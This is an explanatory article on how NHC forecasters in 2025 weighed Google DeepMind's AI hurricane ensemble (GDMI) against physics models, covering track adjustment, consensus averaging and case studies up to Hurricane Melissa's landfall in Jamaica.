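
### Why a one-minute forecast still arrives late

NHC calls a model "early" if its output is ready in time for the current forecast, and "late" if it is not. The simple statistical models are early, and the American GFS is late.

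The Google model takes about a minute to make a 15-day forecast, but it can't start until it has ECMWF's analysis of the current atmosphere. The 1200 UTC analysis uses observations made up to three hours before or after that time, so some of them date from as late as 1500, when NHC issues its advisory. A forecast that starts from this analysis therefore can't be ready in time for that advisory, however fast the model runs.

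Forecasters therefore use the previous run. Alet and colleagues put the cutoff for real-time use at six and a half hours after a run's starting time. The 0600 run therefore has to arrive by 1230 to be used in the 1200 cycle, shortly before the forecaster starts the simple models and gathers the rest of the guidance.

The Google model's speed helps here. ENS usually misses the cutoff, so forecasters at 1200 often have only its 0000 run. To forecast a storm's position 48 hours ahead, they use the 54-hour prediction from Google's 0600 run but the 60-hour prediction from the older ENS run. Errors grow with time, so the newer run has an advantage even if the two models are equally good.

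NHC accepts a late model's run for up to 12 hours after its starting time, so a 0000 run can serve the 0600 and 1200 cycles but not the 1800 cycle. An adjusted model therefore stays in the guidance if one run is missing but drops out if two in a row are missing. Cangialosi and colleagues score adjusted forecasts the same way whether the original run was 6 or 12 hours old, so a model's published error may include some forecasts made from older data.

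### Moving the old run to the storm's new position

By 1200 UTC, the forecaster has a new estimate of where the storm is, and the 0600 run is unlikely to match it exactly. To correct the mismatch, NHC's software takes the run's forecast from hour 6 to hour 126, smooths it, and then shifts it so that hour 6 matches the storm's observed position and intensity. Hour 6 of the old run becomes hour 0 of the new forecast, and hour 126 becomes hour 120, the end of NHC's five-day forecast.

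Here is an invented example. The 0600 run predicts that the storm's centre will be at 17.7°N at 1200. At 1200, the forecaster places it at 18.0°N, so the run is 0.3 degrees too far south. A degree of latitude is 60 nautical miles, which makes the error 18 nautical miles. The software moves the whole later track north by that amount:

| Time | Hour of the 0600 run | Latitude in the run | Hour of the adjusted forecast | Adjusted latitude |
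|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1200 UTC today | 6 | 17.7°N | 0 | 18.0°N |
| 1200 UTC tomorrow | 30 | 19.5°N | 24 | 19.8°N |
| 1200 UTC in two days | 54 | 21.6°N | 48 | 21.9°N |
| 1200 UTC in five days | 126 | 28.0°N | 120 | 28.3°N |

The software also matches the starting intensity to the forecaster's estimate. If the run predicts a maximum wind of 50 knots at 1200 and the forecaster estimates 60, the adjusted forecast starts at 60. This is particularly useful for the Google model because its network never receives the storm's measured wind speed.

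GDMI is the average of Google's ensemble, adjusted by this process. The final "I" stands for "interpolated", as in NHC's labels for other adjusted models, such as GFSI for the GFS and EMXI for ECMWF's main model. When NHC first developed the method, late models supplied positions only at intervals of 12 hours or more, so the software had to fill in the positions between them before it could shift a track by six hours.

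In the *Nature* paper, Alet and colleagues call this process "earlification". A referee could not easily find the term in earlier work on tropical cyclones and thought it sounded like a new name for an established practice. The researchers explained that they were imitating what NHC and other centres already do, and added a diagram of the steps. They made the same adjustment in their tests, so the results are closer to what a forecaster would have received than scores for the raw output.

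### What the adjustment cannot repair

The shift changes where the track starts but not its shape. Suppose the 0600 run turns the storm north a day too late because it mispredicts the movement of an approaching low-pressure system. By the fifth day, the storm could be hundreds of miles from its predicted position, and moving the track by 18 miles would make little difference. The shift can even make a forecast worse. If the run starts too far south but later returns to the correct path, shifting the whole track north adds an error to the later positions.

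The rest of the predicted atmosphere stays as it was. By 1200, an aircraft may have found stronger steering winds north of the storm than the model predicted. The software uses the new estimates of the storm's position and intensity, but it does not recalculate the forecast with those winds. That would require data assimilation, the process weather centres use to produce a new analysis. Another *Nature* referee said that "earlification" is not data assimilation, and the researchers agreed. New wind measurements can affect the Google model only through ECMWF's next analysis.

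The shift can also make the intensity forecast less reliable near land. Suppose the original run keeps the storm's centre over warm water, 10 nautical miles south of a mountainous island. The 18-mile shift moves the centre 8 miles inland. Mountains would weaken a real storm on that path, but the intensity forecast still comes from a run in which the centre stayed at sea. A forecaster who notices this has to lower the intensity by judgment or rely more on other models.

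The observed position may also be wrong. In the WMO training exercise, the aircraft and satellite estimates of the storm's centre differed by nearly twice the shift in the example above. If the forecaster places the storm too far north, the software moves every adjusted model too far north. Agreement between the adjusted models at the start of the forecast is therefore weak evidence that they are right, because the software has moved them all to the same starting position.

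### How the forecasts reached forecasters

Forecasters could see the Google model's own forecasts on Weather Lab and compare its adjusted average, GDMI, with the rest of NHC's guidance. Weather Lab and GDMI could therefore show different positions for the same storm at the same time, even though they came from the same run.

NHC also displayed the ensemble in an experimental cloud version of AWIPS, the software that National Weather Service forecasters use to view and combine weather data. A screenshot that the Weather Service published from Tropical Storm Gabrielle shows Google's ensemble alongside NOAA's own AI ensemble. Forecasters could compare the two in one place instead of switching between websites.

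Seeing the whole ensemble matters because the average can hide a split among the members. If 25 members predict that a storm will move west into the Gulf and 25 predict that it will turn north into the Atlantic, the average track may run up the middle of Florida, where no member predicts the storm will go. GDMI would show that middle track, but a forecaster looking at the ensemble display would see two groups and know that the average was a poor guide.

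GDMI was not ready when the season began, so Cangialosi and colleagues had to leave the first two Atlantic storms (Andrea and Barry, both in June) and the first five eastern North Pacific storms out of their comparisons with it. The next Atlantic storm, Chantal, formed on 4 July, which suggests that GDMI became available around the start of July. Google was already publishing forecasts during Andrea, as the News4JAX map shows, so forecasters could see the model's own output before they had the adjusted version.

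The most important storm missing from NHC's 2025 scores for GDMI was Erick, the fifth storm of the eastern Pacific season. It strengthened rapidly into a major hurricane and hit southern Mexico on 19 June.

After that, GDMI arrived regularly enough for NHC to assess it. Cangialosi and colleagues compared only models available at least two-thirds of the time at every lead time, and GDMI met that standard in both oceans. It was the only AI weather model in their Atlantic track comparison. They also reported that some of the season's AI models did not arrive on time often enough for forecasters to use them routinely, but did not name them.

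## How forecasters weighed the model against physics models

In the summer of 2025, an NHC forecaster could compare GDMI's track with those of the GFS, the IFS, HAFS and the consensus aids about an hour into each forecast cycle. When the tracks disagreed, the forecaster could follow one model, average several, or stay close to the previous official forecast.

Following one model works well if the forecaster can tell beforehand which will be right. Suppose half the models take a storm along the coast, half take it 200 nautical miles out to sea, and one group will be right. A track midway between them will miss by 100 miles either way. If the two outcomes are equally likely, choosing one group also gives an average error of 100 miles, but the forecast misses by 200 miles half the time. If the forecaster has good reason to give the offshore group a 70% chance, choosing it cuts the average error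 to 60 miles, though the forecast still misses by 200 miles three times in ten. A new model is useful here if it helps the forecaster estimate those odds better.

Staying near the last forecast also guards against overreacting to changes between model runs. The next run may reverse a shift that looks important now.

### The record so far

The strongest reason to move the official track towards GDMI was its accuracy. In June the evidence came from tests on the storms of 2023 and 2024. By late August forecasters also had GDMI's results for Hurricane Erin, the season's first Atlantic hurricane, which it had forecast very well.

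But when Humberto formed on 24 September, GDMI had a live record of only five earlier Atlantic storms. Because forecasts for the same storm share much of their error, Alet and colleagues resampled whole storms instead of individual forecasts in their significance tests. Freedman reports for CNN, in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, that NHC's Wallace Hogsett played down the model's results on any single storm and put more weight on a whole season. A Google DeepMind representative gave the same warning.

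Forecasters in 2025 had to weigh the model without the results that followed in 2026. *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), from the Miami television station Local 10, reports figures from former NHC branch chief James Franklin for the 2026 season up to 6 September. GDMI again had the lowest track errors of any publicly available guidance across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific.

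Forecasters also couldn't judge AI models as a group, or assume that a model that predicted tracks well would predict intensity well. ECMWF's AI model predicted tracks better than the IFS in 2025, but Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) called it "a total flop" on intensity, with essentially no skill.

Another concern was how AI models would handle storms unlike those in their training data. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) describes earlier evaluations in which such models did poorly on record-breaking weather and severe cyclones. It then compares three AI models with ECMWF's physics ensemble on 178 tropical cyclones. The two models in operational use had a larger percentage advantage over the physics ensemble near cyclones than globally. This is reassuring about cyclones in general, but less so about record-breaking ones.

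Tests on past storms gave few clues about when GDMI was likely to fail. Alet and colleagues mapped the differences between their model's intensity errors and those of HAFS. HAFS did better in a fair number of places, but neither the ocean basin nor the distance from land clearly explained which ones. In their replies to the referees, the researchers also reported that their model's average advantage over HAFS was about the same for weak storms as for major hurricanes. The model's track and intensity errors were almost uncorrelated, so a good track forecast was little indication of a good intensity forecast.

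The paper's first draft suggested that a forecaster could compare two models' errors early in a storm's life and adjust later forecasts accordingly. A referee couldn't see the pattern in the maps, and the researchers withdrew the suggestion because they had not tested it. The same referee noted that the model seemed to outperform HAFS and ECMWF's ensemble by the most when storms were changing direction, though the only evidence so far is the referee's impression of some maps. If confirmed, this would be valuable because the timing of a turn often determines whether a storm reaches land.

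### Why GDMI's forecasts are hard to explain

NHC forecasters publish their reasoning with every forecast, and an AI model gives them less material for that explanation. Franklin told CNN that AI models are "kind of a black box" and that Google's is in some ways harder to use than the IFS or the GFS. Google's model is based on patterns in past data and isn't tied to physics, so Franklin thinks it could produce almost any answer.

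Forecasters can often trace a physics model's errors to a cause. Google's researchers discussed with NHC forecasters why HAFS predicts tracks less accurately than the best global models. They told a referee that interactions between its nested grids can lose some of the large-scale flow that steers a storm, that some of its settings for small-scale processes are tuned mainly for intensity, and that it runs only once, so it can't benefit from averaging. A forecaster who knows this has reason to give a HAFS track less weight when a distant weather system is steering the storm. In 2025 forecasters were only beginning to learn GDMI's weaknesses in the same way.

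GDMI's track forecast is easier to examine than its intensity forecast. Most of the model's track skill comes from its global weather forecast, so a forecaster with access to those maps can look for the cause of a predicted turn. If the track bends north on the third day, the maps should show a gap in the high-pressure ridge that had been holding the storm to the south, and the forecaster can check whether physics models predict the same gap. The network predicts the storm's maximum wind separately from the maps, which show a broader and weaker storm, so a forecaster can't use them to find out why the predicted wind is, for example, 130 knots rather than 100.

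The ensemble helps a little because forecasters know how to interpret a group of tracks. But all its members start from the same analysis and come from four networks trained on the same data, so they can agree closely and still all be wrong.

If a model has smaller errors, a forecaster's inability to explain it probably matters little for a storm much like those in the model's record, because forecasters can judge from that record how far to trust it. An explanation matters more when the storm is unusual, because past errors are then a poorer guide. Hogsett told the National Weather Service that research is under way to help forecasters understand why an AI model produces a particular answer, and he expected a more complete picture in a few years.

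### Why different errors help

A forecaster can include GDMI in an average without deciding that it is the best model. How much it helps depends on how different its errors are from those of the other models.

Suppose two models have errors e₁ and e₂, both with the same typical size s (strictly, the root-mean-square error) and no consistent bias. Let r be the correlation between their errors, so that r is 1 if the errors always match and 0 if they are unrelated. The error of the average is (e₁ + e₂)/2. Squaring this and taking the mean gives:

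(s² + s² + 2rs²)/4 = s²(1 + r)/2

The typical error of the average is the square root of that, or s × √((1 + r)/2). The table applies the formula to two models that each have a typical error of 80 nautical miles. The last column keeps one model's error at 80 and shows how large the other's can be before their average is no better than the 80-mile model alone.

| Correlation between errors | Typical error of the average (n mi) | Largest useful error for the other model (n mi) |
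|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.9 | 78 | 84 |
| 0.4 | 67 | 110 |
| 0 | 57 | 139 |

Averaging the two models' forecasts reduces the error by only 2 miles if their errors have a correlation of 0.9, but by 13 miles if the correlation is 0.4. At the lower correlation, averaging would still help even if the other model's error were more than a third larger.

The same effect appears when a new model joins a larger group. If four physics models each have a typical error of 80 miles, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9 with one another, their average has an error of 77 miles. Adding a fifth model of the same kind leaves the error at 77. Adding an equally inaccurate model whose errors have a correlation of only 0.4 with those of the other four lowers it to 70. A plain average gives that model one-fifth of the weight. Giving it nearly half would lower the error to 66, so a weighted consensus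 can be more accurate than one that treats its members equally.

These correlations are invented. Real ones vary with the storm and the lead time, and are probably highest early in the forecast because the adjusted models share a starting position.

In live use, the model takes account of NHC forecasters' judgment that a cyclone exists. According to the researchers' replies, some forecasters asked Google to make future versions that don't rely on that judgment, so that they could get a separate opinion on whether a storm had formed.

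### Adding the model to NHC's consensus

Alet and colleagues tested whether their model would improve the consensus aids that NHC already uses. They added the average of Google's ensemble to the consensus as a single member, much as existing aids may include the average of a physics ensemble. They then combined the members using weights, for both track and intensity forecasts.

For intensity, the version with Google's model beat IVCN, one of NHC's standard consensus aids, at all lead times up to five days. The draft had claimed an advantage up to six days, but the researchers corrected this after a referee objected. The referee wrote that adding the model "greatly improves" the skill of NHC's track and intensity consensus.

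Another referee asked how the researchers had chosen the weights, which data they had used, and whether the weights changed with lead time or ocean basin. Weights fitted to the same storms used for scoring would overstate the improvement a forecaster could expect on new storms. The researchers added these details to the paper.

Google's model was more accurate than the physics models in the 2023–24 tests, so adding it could have improved the consensus even if its errors were closely correlated with theirs. The improvement therefore doesn't prove that its errors are unusually independent. The distinction hardly matters to a forecaster, because either explanation is a reason to include the model. It would matter more if physics models became as accurate, because the remaining benefit would then depend on the differences between their errors and those of Google's model.

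### Erin: agreement on the track, and a strong physics model

According to *2025 Atlantic Hurricane Season in review*, from the hurricane news site The Eyewall, Google's model showed a week in advance that Erin might form. But it also predicted that a tropical disturbance just ahead of Erin would become a storm, which never happened. Several other models, including ECMWF's, made the same mistake, so their agreement was misleading.

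On 8 August some models took the system that became Erin as far west as the south-eastern United States. The main uncertainty was whether it would have room to turn north-west near the Caribbean islands. By the time Erin became a tropical storm on 11 August, confidence in the turn was growing and the models agreed well on the track. When models agree this well, a new model can refine the forecast, but the forecaster has no difficult choice to make.

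Intensity was harder to forecast. In the presentation *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, Reinhart, a senior hurricane specialist at NHC, said that Erin struggled for its first few days and then strengthened by 75 knots in 24 hours. It reached Category 5, the highest category, on 16 August.

Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025) reported soon after the storm that, by Franklin's figures, GDMI ranked first for both track and intensity over the first three days and remained competitive up to five days. The intensity result is more impressive because Google had not yet upgraded the tracker.

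At longer range, HAFS, a physics model, predicted Erin's track better than GDMI did. Global models usually predict tracks better than HAFS, so a forecaster who discounted it for that reason would have given too little weight to some of the best long-range guidance for the storm. The Eyewall's review also listed HAFS among the best track models for Erin, along with Google's model and HCCA, and listed HMON, an older regional physics model, among the best for intensity.

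Physics models had other successes. In the eastern Pacific, Cangialosi and colleagues found that the two versions of HAFS predicted intensity better than GDMI from 60 hours onwards. When asked for a storm on which AI had improved the forecast, Hogsett chose Hurricane Melissa but added that traditional models had done better in other cases.

### Gabrielle: a shared starting error

Gabrielle formed on 17 September after a long quiet spell. NHC first classified it as a tropical depression that morning. Later analysis found that it did not yet have a well-defined centre, and that one formed farther north. It became a tropical storm that afternoon.

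If the forecaster's starting position is too far south, all the adjusted models share the error, and averaging them can't remove it. The forecaster has to notice that the centre may be re-forming, which depends more on satellite images than on model guidance.

Gabrielle later turned north and north-east, passing east of Bermuda, and at one point strengthened by 50 knots in a day. The Eyewall judged that Google's model predicted its track very well, but that almost no other model beat NHC's own forecasts of track or intensity within five days. GDMI's track was the only forecast that might have given NHC's forecasters reason to shift their own further.

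### Humberto and Imelda: two storms close together

Humberto formed a week after Gabrielle, with another disturbance, labelled 94L, to its west. Two cyclones that are close together can swing around each other, or one can change the winds that steer the other. An error in the forecast for one storm can therefore cause an error in the forecast for the other.

The Storm2K forum's thread *NATL* preserves an early NHC discussion of Humberto. The forecaster expected the disturbance 94L to complicate the storm's steering in two or three days and warned that confidence was lower than normal. With no good reason to prefer one model, the forecaster kept the track close to the previous forecast and roughly in the middle of the guidance.

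In its eleventh discussion of Humberto, issued after the storm had become a hurricane, the National Hurricane Center moved the forecast track slightly east and made the storm a little faster on days four and five. The forecaster wrote that the new track lay "between the Google DeepMind ensemble mean and the previous prediction". Google's model must therefore have predicted a path farther east, a faster storm, or both, and the forecaster moved only part of the way towards it.

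In the same discussion, the forecaster explained why Humberto was expected to turn. High pressure would steer it west or north-west for about a day. The storm would then turn north, and by the fourth day a trough of low pressure leaving Canada would carry it quickly north-east. The Google model helped the forecaster decide where to put the track, and the discussion gave readers a physical reason for it, which is one way to use a model whose workings are hard to see.

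The forecaster kept the intensity forecast very close to the previous one, which was at the high end of the guidance for the next day or so. Humberto peaked as a Category 5 hurricane on 27 September and passed close enough to Bermuda to prompt a tropical storm watch, according to NHC's report on the storm, *Hurricane Humberto* (Hagen 2025). Cangialosi and colleagues found that NHC's track errors for Humberto were generally low, but that its intensity errors were large while the storm was strengthening rapidly.

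The disturbance to the west became Imelda. NHC began issuing advisories on 26 September, before the system was a tropical cyclone, because it threatened land. According to Reinhart, the long-range guidance had split into two groups of tracks, and nearby Humberto added to the uncertainty. NHC never predicted a US landfall, but its early forecasts put Imelda closer to the south-eastern coast than it came. Forecasting a track between a group near the coast and one farther out would produce this kind of error.

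NHC also tried to reduce the disagreement by collecting more measurements for the models. On several missions, its Gulfstream IV jet flew around both systems in a single flight, which Reinhart says no one had done before. The measurements could also help Google's model, but only through ECMWF's analysis.

The next part of The Eyewall's *2025 Atlantic Hurricane Season in review* reports that Google's model again did very well on track, as did the UK Met Office's global physics model, one of a group that took Imelda farther east. The better path was therefore available from a physics model too, but it was hard to recognise as the better one. NHC's track errors were much larger for Imelda than for the season's strongest storms, although The Eyewall notes that they were below the five-year average for forecasts 36 to 60 hours ahead.

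The forecasters faced two possible mistakes with different consequences, and could not yet know that the eastern tracks would prove better. A forecast too close to the coast leads some people to prepare for a storm that misses them, while one too far out to sea can leave people in the storm's path unprepared. A forecaster may therefore reasonably want stronger evidence before moving the forecast track away from land than the average track error alone would require.

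### Staying close to the previous forecast

Forecasters also value consistency because people use the forecast to plan. If the five-day position moves 150 miles west in one advisory and back six hours later, an emergency manager may start preparations in the wrong place and then trust the next change less. Cangialosi and colleagues describe a steady forecast as a more reliable basis for decisions. NHC's long-range Atlantic tracks have been steadier than even TVCA's, which are about as accurate.

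The previous forecast can also improve the new one. It was based on older data, but its errors partly differ from those of the latest models, so combining it with them can cancel some of the random changes between runs.

Adjusting the official track gradually delays the correction when a shift in the model turns out to be right. If GDMI's five-day position moves 120 nautical miles east of the official track and stays there, and the forecaster closes a third of the remaining gap in each six-hour cycle, the official track is still 80 miles away after one cycle, 53 after two and 24 after a full day. If GDMI instead reverses the shift after six hours, the same caution limits the unnecessary change to 40 miles.

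How far forecasters move their forecast when a model shifts should depend on how often that model's shifts prove right. GDMI averages up to 50 forecasts, so random differences between runs should affect it less than a single run of the GFS or the IFS. A shift of the same size should therefore count for more when it comes from GDMI. But forecasters can learn how much more only by watching the model through many storms, and no one had done that yet in 2025.

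The season's results suggest that forecasters could sometimes have moved further toward GDMI. Following it completely would have made the Atlantic track forecasts slightly more accurate, on average, up to three days ahead. For Fernand, a weak storm that stayed at sea in August, NHC's track errors were unusually large, while The Eyewall judged that Google's model had done well. These results don't show that forecasters held back for the sake of consistency, and they may have had good reasons at the time to prefer other models.

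Hogsett urged the public to focus on the official forecast, which Hogsett described as more skilful and consistent over many storms than any individual model. GDMI's short-range Atlantic track forecasts in 2025 were an exception, as they were more accurate than the official ones. Forecasters' caution also became more visible, because anyone could use Weather Lab to see where Google's forecast had moved before the official track followed.

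## Hurricane Melissa, October 2025

Melissa was the last Atlantic storm of 2025 and by far the deadliest. It formed in the central Caribbean on 21 October, barely moved for several days, and hit south-western Jamaica on 28 October with winds of 160 knots. Only two other Atlantic hurricanes on record, the Labor Day hurricane of 1935 and Dorian in 2019, made landfall with winds as strong. NHC's final report, summarised in The Watchers' *Post-season NHC report finds Melissa tied for strongest Atlantic hurricane* (2026), puts the landfall near New Hope at 1725 UTC (1:25 p.m. in Miami).

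### Why the storm was hard to forecast

An area of high pressure over the Lesser Antilles was pushing Melissa north-east, while another, building in from Mexico, pushed it south-west. On 23 October the two almost cancelled out, and the storm drifted slightly west of north at 2 knots. At that speed, an error of a knot or two in the predicted steering winds could change the forecast direction of travel, though it would hardly matter for a fast-moving storm.

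The centre also kept re-forming. Thunderstorms clustered on one side of a broad, loose circulation, and a new centre could form near them and replace the old one. On the morning of 24 October, an aircraft found the centre well east-south-east of its position the night before. Forecasters couldn't tell whether the storm had moved or a new centre had formed.

Melissa's path also depended on how quickly it organised. An NHC discussion from the afternoon of 21 October, preserved in a Storm2K thread, *NATL*, describes two possibilities. If the storm organised as the American GFS model predicted, it could turn north-east and cross Hispaniola, the island that Haiti shares with the Dominican Republic. If wind shear (a change in wind with height) kept it lopsided, it would probably stall and then drift west. A model that misjudged the storm's early structure could therefore predict a path over the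 wrong country. The path also affected the storm's strength, because a westward drift would keep it over very warm water for days.

Even ECMWF's models, which usually forecast tracks well, struggled with Melissa's. Magnusson and Prates, in *Hurricane Melissa*, report that between 20 and 22 October the centre's physics and AI ensembles both had the storm turning north too early, so that on average it reached Jamaica's latitude too soon and too far east. Forecasts from around 25 October still had this fault and showed a risk to the eastern end of the island. The members of both ensembles varied widely, which at least gave forecasters reason not to trust the average.

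### From the first advisory to landfall

The table lists the official intensity forecasts from NHC's archived discussions. A hurricane is major at 96 knots or more (Category 3). Category 4 starts at 113 knots and Category 5 at 137. Times are local to Miami.

| Advisory | Time before landfall | Storm's wind (kt) | Highest wind in the official forecast (kt) | Google's 50 ensemble members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
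| 21 Oct, 11 a.m. | 7 days 2 hours | 45 | 70 | No count for intensity |
| 23 Oct, 5 p.m. | 4 days 20 hours | 40 | 125 | All reach Category 3 or higher |
| 24 Oct, 11 a.m. | 4 days 2 hours | 40 | 130 | All reach Category 4 or higher |
| 25 Oct, 5 a.m. | 3 days 8 hours | 60 | 135 | 41 at Category 4 or 5 after 60 hours |
| 25 Oct, 11 a.m. | 3 days 2 hours | 60 | 135 | About 40 reach Category 5 |
| 25 Oct, 5 p.m. | 2 days 20 hours | 80 | 140 | About 40 reach Category 5 |
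| 26 Oct, 5 p.m. | 1 day 20 hours | 125 | 140 | 48 reach Category 5 |

The National Hurricane Center's (NHC) *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 1* (2025) describes a clear split among the models. The GFS and HWRF, an older regional model, took the storm north-east, while others had it stall or drift west. The forecasters checked the American, European and Google ensembles and found that most members kept Melissa in the Caribbean, so they placed the official track between Google's average and HCCA, the weighted consensus. They were right to reject the north-eastward turn but wrong about intensity. Their intensity forecast stayed closest to HCCA, and they expected strengthening to be "slow and steady, not rapid". They forecast winds of 70 knots for the morning of 26 October, but by 5 a.m. that day NHC estimated them at 120 knots.

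Two days later the storm was slightly weaker, but the forecast was very different. In *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 10* (2025), NHC's Philippe Papin predicted that the ragged 40-knot storm would become a 125-knot hurricane and still have that strength near western Jamaica five days later. Some regional physics models predicted an even stronger storm. Papin's forecast was closest to GDMI's, and many of Google's ensemble members exceeded 125 knots. Melissa was 35 knots stronger at landfall than Papin predicted, but he was right that it would be a major hurricane.

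Google's model was less steady in its track forecasts that day. Its average track jumped from the north-eastern side of the guidance to the south-western side, close to ECMWF's main model, while both versions of HAFS shifted the other way. Papin took the shifts as a sign of uncertainty and moved the official track only slightly south, to a blend of HCCA and GDMI.

The next morning Papin used the same blend in *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 13* (2025). The models now agreed better that Melissa would drift slowly west for three days, but they still differed on when it would turn north-east and how fast it would then move. The official four-day forecast for the morning of 28 October was 11 nautical miles from the storm's actual position. An error that small was partly luck, since NHC's five-day forecasts for Melissa missed by about 100 nautical miles on average.

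By early on 25 October, physics-based guidance also strongly favoured rapid intensification. *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 16* (2025) cited an index based on physics models that gave a very high probability of a 55-knot rise in 48 hours.

Six hours later, GDMI and ECMWF's AI model forecast a track west or slightly south of west, while two physics models, ECMWF's and HAFS, forecast a track west-north-west, towards Jamaica. Over the following day Melissa moved slightly south of west, as the AI models had predicted, and stayed over some of the warmest deep water in the Atlantic basin.

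About 40 of the 50 members of Google's ensemble now reached Category 5. In *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 17* (2025), Papin wrote, "I am not ready to forecast that intensity yet given the track uncertainty". NHC kept its forecast peak at 135 knots. Because it gives wind speeds in steps of 5 knots, this was the highest value it could issue without predicting Category 5.

At 5 p.m., Papin raised the forecast peak to 140 knots, a Category 5 intensity, in *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 18* (2025). The share of Google's ensemble members reaching Category 5 had not changed since the morning, but other evidence had. Satellite images showed an eye forming, and a microwave image showed a ring that often precedes rapid intensification. The estimated wind had risen from 60 to 80 knots. The GFS, an outlier to the east since the storm formed, now also showed Melissa reaching Jamaica,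 and the latest run of one version of HAFS predicted Category 5. Google's ensemble had predicted this outcome for several cycles, but the forecaster waited until observations and physics models supported it.

At 11 p.m. another forecaster kept the 140-knot peak in *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 19* (2025), citing the regional hurricane models without mentioning Google's. Melissa reached Category 5 by 5 a.m. on 27 October, within a few hours of the time Papin had predicted.

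The forecasters expected Melissa to weaken a little before landfall, partly because a new ring of thunderstorms might form around the eye and replace the old one. Instead, it hit Jamaica with winds of 160 knots, just below its peak of 165. Only a day before landfall, *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 25* (2025) forecast winds of 140 knots just off the south coast.

### How much notice Jamaica had

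Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin (2025) wrote in *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* that NHC gave almost three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall in Jamaica. The archived forecasts support a slightly weaker claim. The first Category 5 forecast came 2 days and 20 hours before landfall, but it put the peak over open water and had the wind down to 130 knots, or Category 4, by the time the storm was just south of Jamaica. Papin expected it to be "at least" Category 4 or 5 at landfall. The next morning, in *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 20* (2025), another forecaster explicitly predicted a Category 4 landfall.

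Jamaica had nearly three days' notice that the hurricane heading for it would reach Category 5, but less notice that it would still be a Category 5 at landfall. The forecasters wrote several times that a Category 4 landfall and a Category 5 landfall would differ little in practice, because both cause catastrophic damage.

People also had less time to prepare than these figures suggest, because Melissa moved so slowly that heavy rain and strong winds could reach Jamaica long before the eye. On 23 October NHC urged Jamaicans to rush their preparations because bad weather could begin the next day or the day after. At 5 a.m. on 25 October it told them to finish that day, and at 11 p.m. it said "Seek shelter now". The first Category 5 forecast came between those two messages, when most of the preparation time had passed. The forecasts of 23 and 24 October, which already showed a Category 4 hurricane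 near western Jamaica, were therefore probably more useful.

### How much credit Google's model deserves

Reinhart reported that GDMI's track forecasts for Melissa were comparable to or slightly better than the official forecasts and considerably better than those of every other individual model. NHC's average five-day track error for Melissa was about half its typical error over the previous five years.

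The official intensity forecasts had smaller errors than all the guidance, including GDMI, at lead times up to four days, so NHC's forecasters did more than copy the Google model. They repeatedly chose values near the top of the guidance, which worked well because Melissa became one of the strongest storms on record. The same approach would do badly for a storm like Jerry. Cangialosi and colleagues note that Jerry, earlier in the season, did not strengthen as NHC had predicted.

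All these scores come from a single storm, which lasted long enough for only about 20 five-day forecasts.

Hogsett told the National Weather Service that the AI models "honed in very early on the likely track and intensity", but Magnusson and Prates found that ECMWF's AI ensemble missed the intensification entirely, while some members of its physics ensemble predicted it. They also found that after Melissa strengthened, ECMWF's analyses gave it a central pressure about 60 hPa too high, making it look much weaker than it was. Google's network also starts from ECMWF's analyses, but its training on storm records probably explains why it could still predict a Category 5 hurricane.

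In August 2026 Google DeepMind wrote that its model had helped NHC "make a historic forecast". The evidence supports this. Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin confirm that NHC had never before predicted Category 5 for a storm so weak at the time of the forecast. In the discussion containing that forecast, NHC gave Google's ensemble as one of its reasons.

A more specific claim in an earlier Google DeepMind post, *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center* (2026), is harder to confirm. The post states that the model predicted a Category 5 landfall in Jamaica with 80% confidence five days ahead, rising to nearly 100% three days ahead. According to NHC's discussions, however, roughly 80% of the members reached Category 5 in the forecast about three days before landfall, and 96% did a day later. Those percentages include members that reached Category 5 at any point, even far out at sea.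 For five days ahead, Papin recorded only that every member became at least a Category 3 hurricane. Google may have counted differently or used other runs, but its post doesn't explain the calculation.

Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reported that DeepMind's model gave forecasters extra confidence to issue unusually aggressive forecasts, and Freedman gave a similar account for CNN. NHC credits a wider range of tools. In their preview, Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin wrote that improved regional hurricane models and new AI ensembles had both made forecasters more confident in predicting rapid strengthening, citing Melissa as an example. Papin's view carries particular weight because Papin made the Category 5 forecast. Google's post also credits HAFS, satellites and the aircraft that flew into the storm.

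The model's influence is clearest in the track forecasts, where it directly affected the official positions. In at least seven discussions between 21 and 27 October, forecasters described the official track as a blend that included Google's average, or as lying between that average and HCCA. Including GDMI probably made the official track more accurate, since the other individual models did considerably worse, but no one has measured by how much.

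The Google model's effect on the intensity forecasts is harder to separate from that of the physics models. On 23 October, some regional models were already predicting a stronger storm than NHC did. Both versions of HAFS had also predicted Category 5 "on and off" in the days before Papin's forecast. A forecaster without GDMI might have trusted those runs and issued the same forecast, or dismissed them as outliers because they kept changing. Google's ensemble was more consistent, with about four-fifths of its members predicting Category 5 in one cycle after another.

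No one can say which choice the forecasters would have made without GDMI, because NHC did not write a second set of forecasts that excluded it. Writing those forecasts now would not settle the question, since every hurricane forecaster knows what Melissa did. The evidence shows that the model was one of several reasons for a bold and largely correct forecast, but not that NHC would have missed the danger without it.

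### What the warning was used for, and the toll

According to a Google DeepMind post, NHC's forecasts gave the Meteorological Service of Jamaica "unprecedented lead time", which allowed officials to mobilise resources and coordinate evacuations. The service's director, Evan Thompson, said in the post that early evacuation and better preparation save lives and livelihoods. The post does not give the number of people who evacuated, or how many of them left earlier because of the forecast. Without such figures, nobody can calculate how many lives the forecast saved, or how many of those to attribute to DeepMind's model.

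NHC's preliminary count was 93 deaths: 45 in Jamaica, 43 in Haiti, 4 in the Dominican Republic and 1 in Cuba. The Watchers gives a total of 95, including two people who died in Florida when a relief aircraft crashed.

In Jamaica the storm raised the sea by 2.1 to 3.3 metres, and 817 mm of rain fell at Knock Patrick. Wind, floods and landslides damaged or destroyed tens of thousands of homes and other structures. The damage came to about $8.8 billion, or 41% of the country's annual economic output. Jamaica then had an outbreak of leptospirosis, a bacterial disease that spreads in floodwater.

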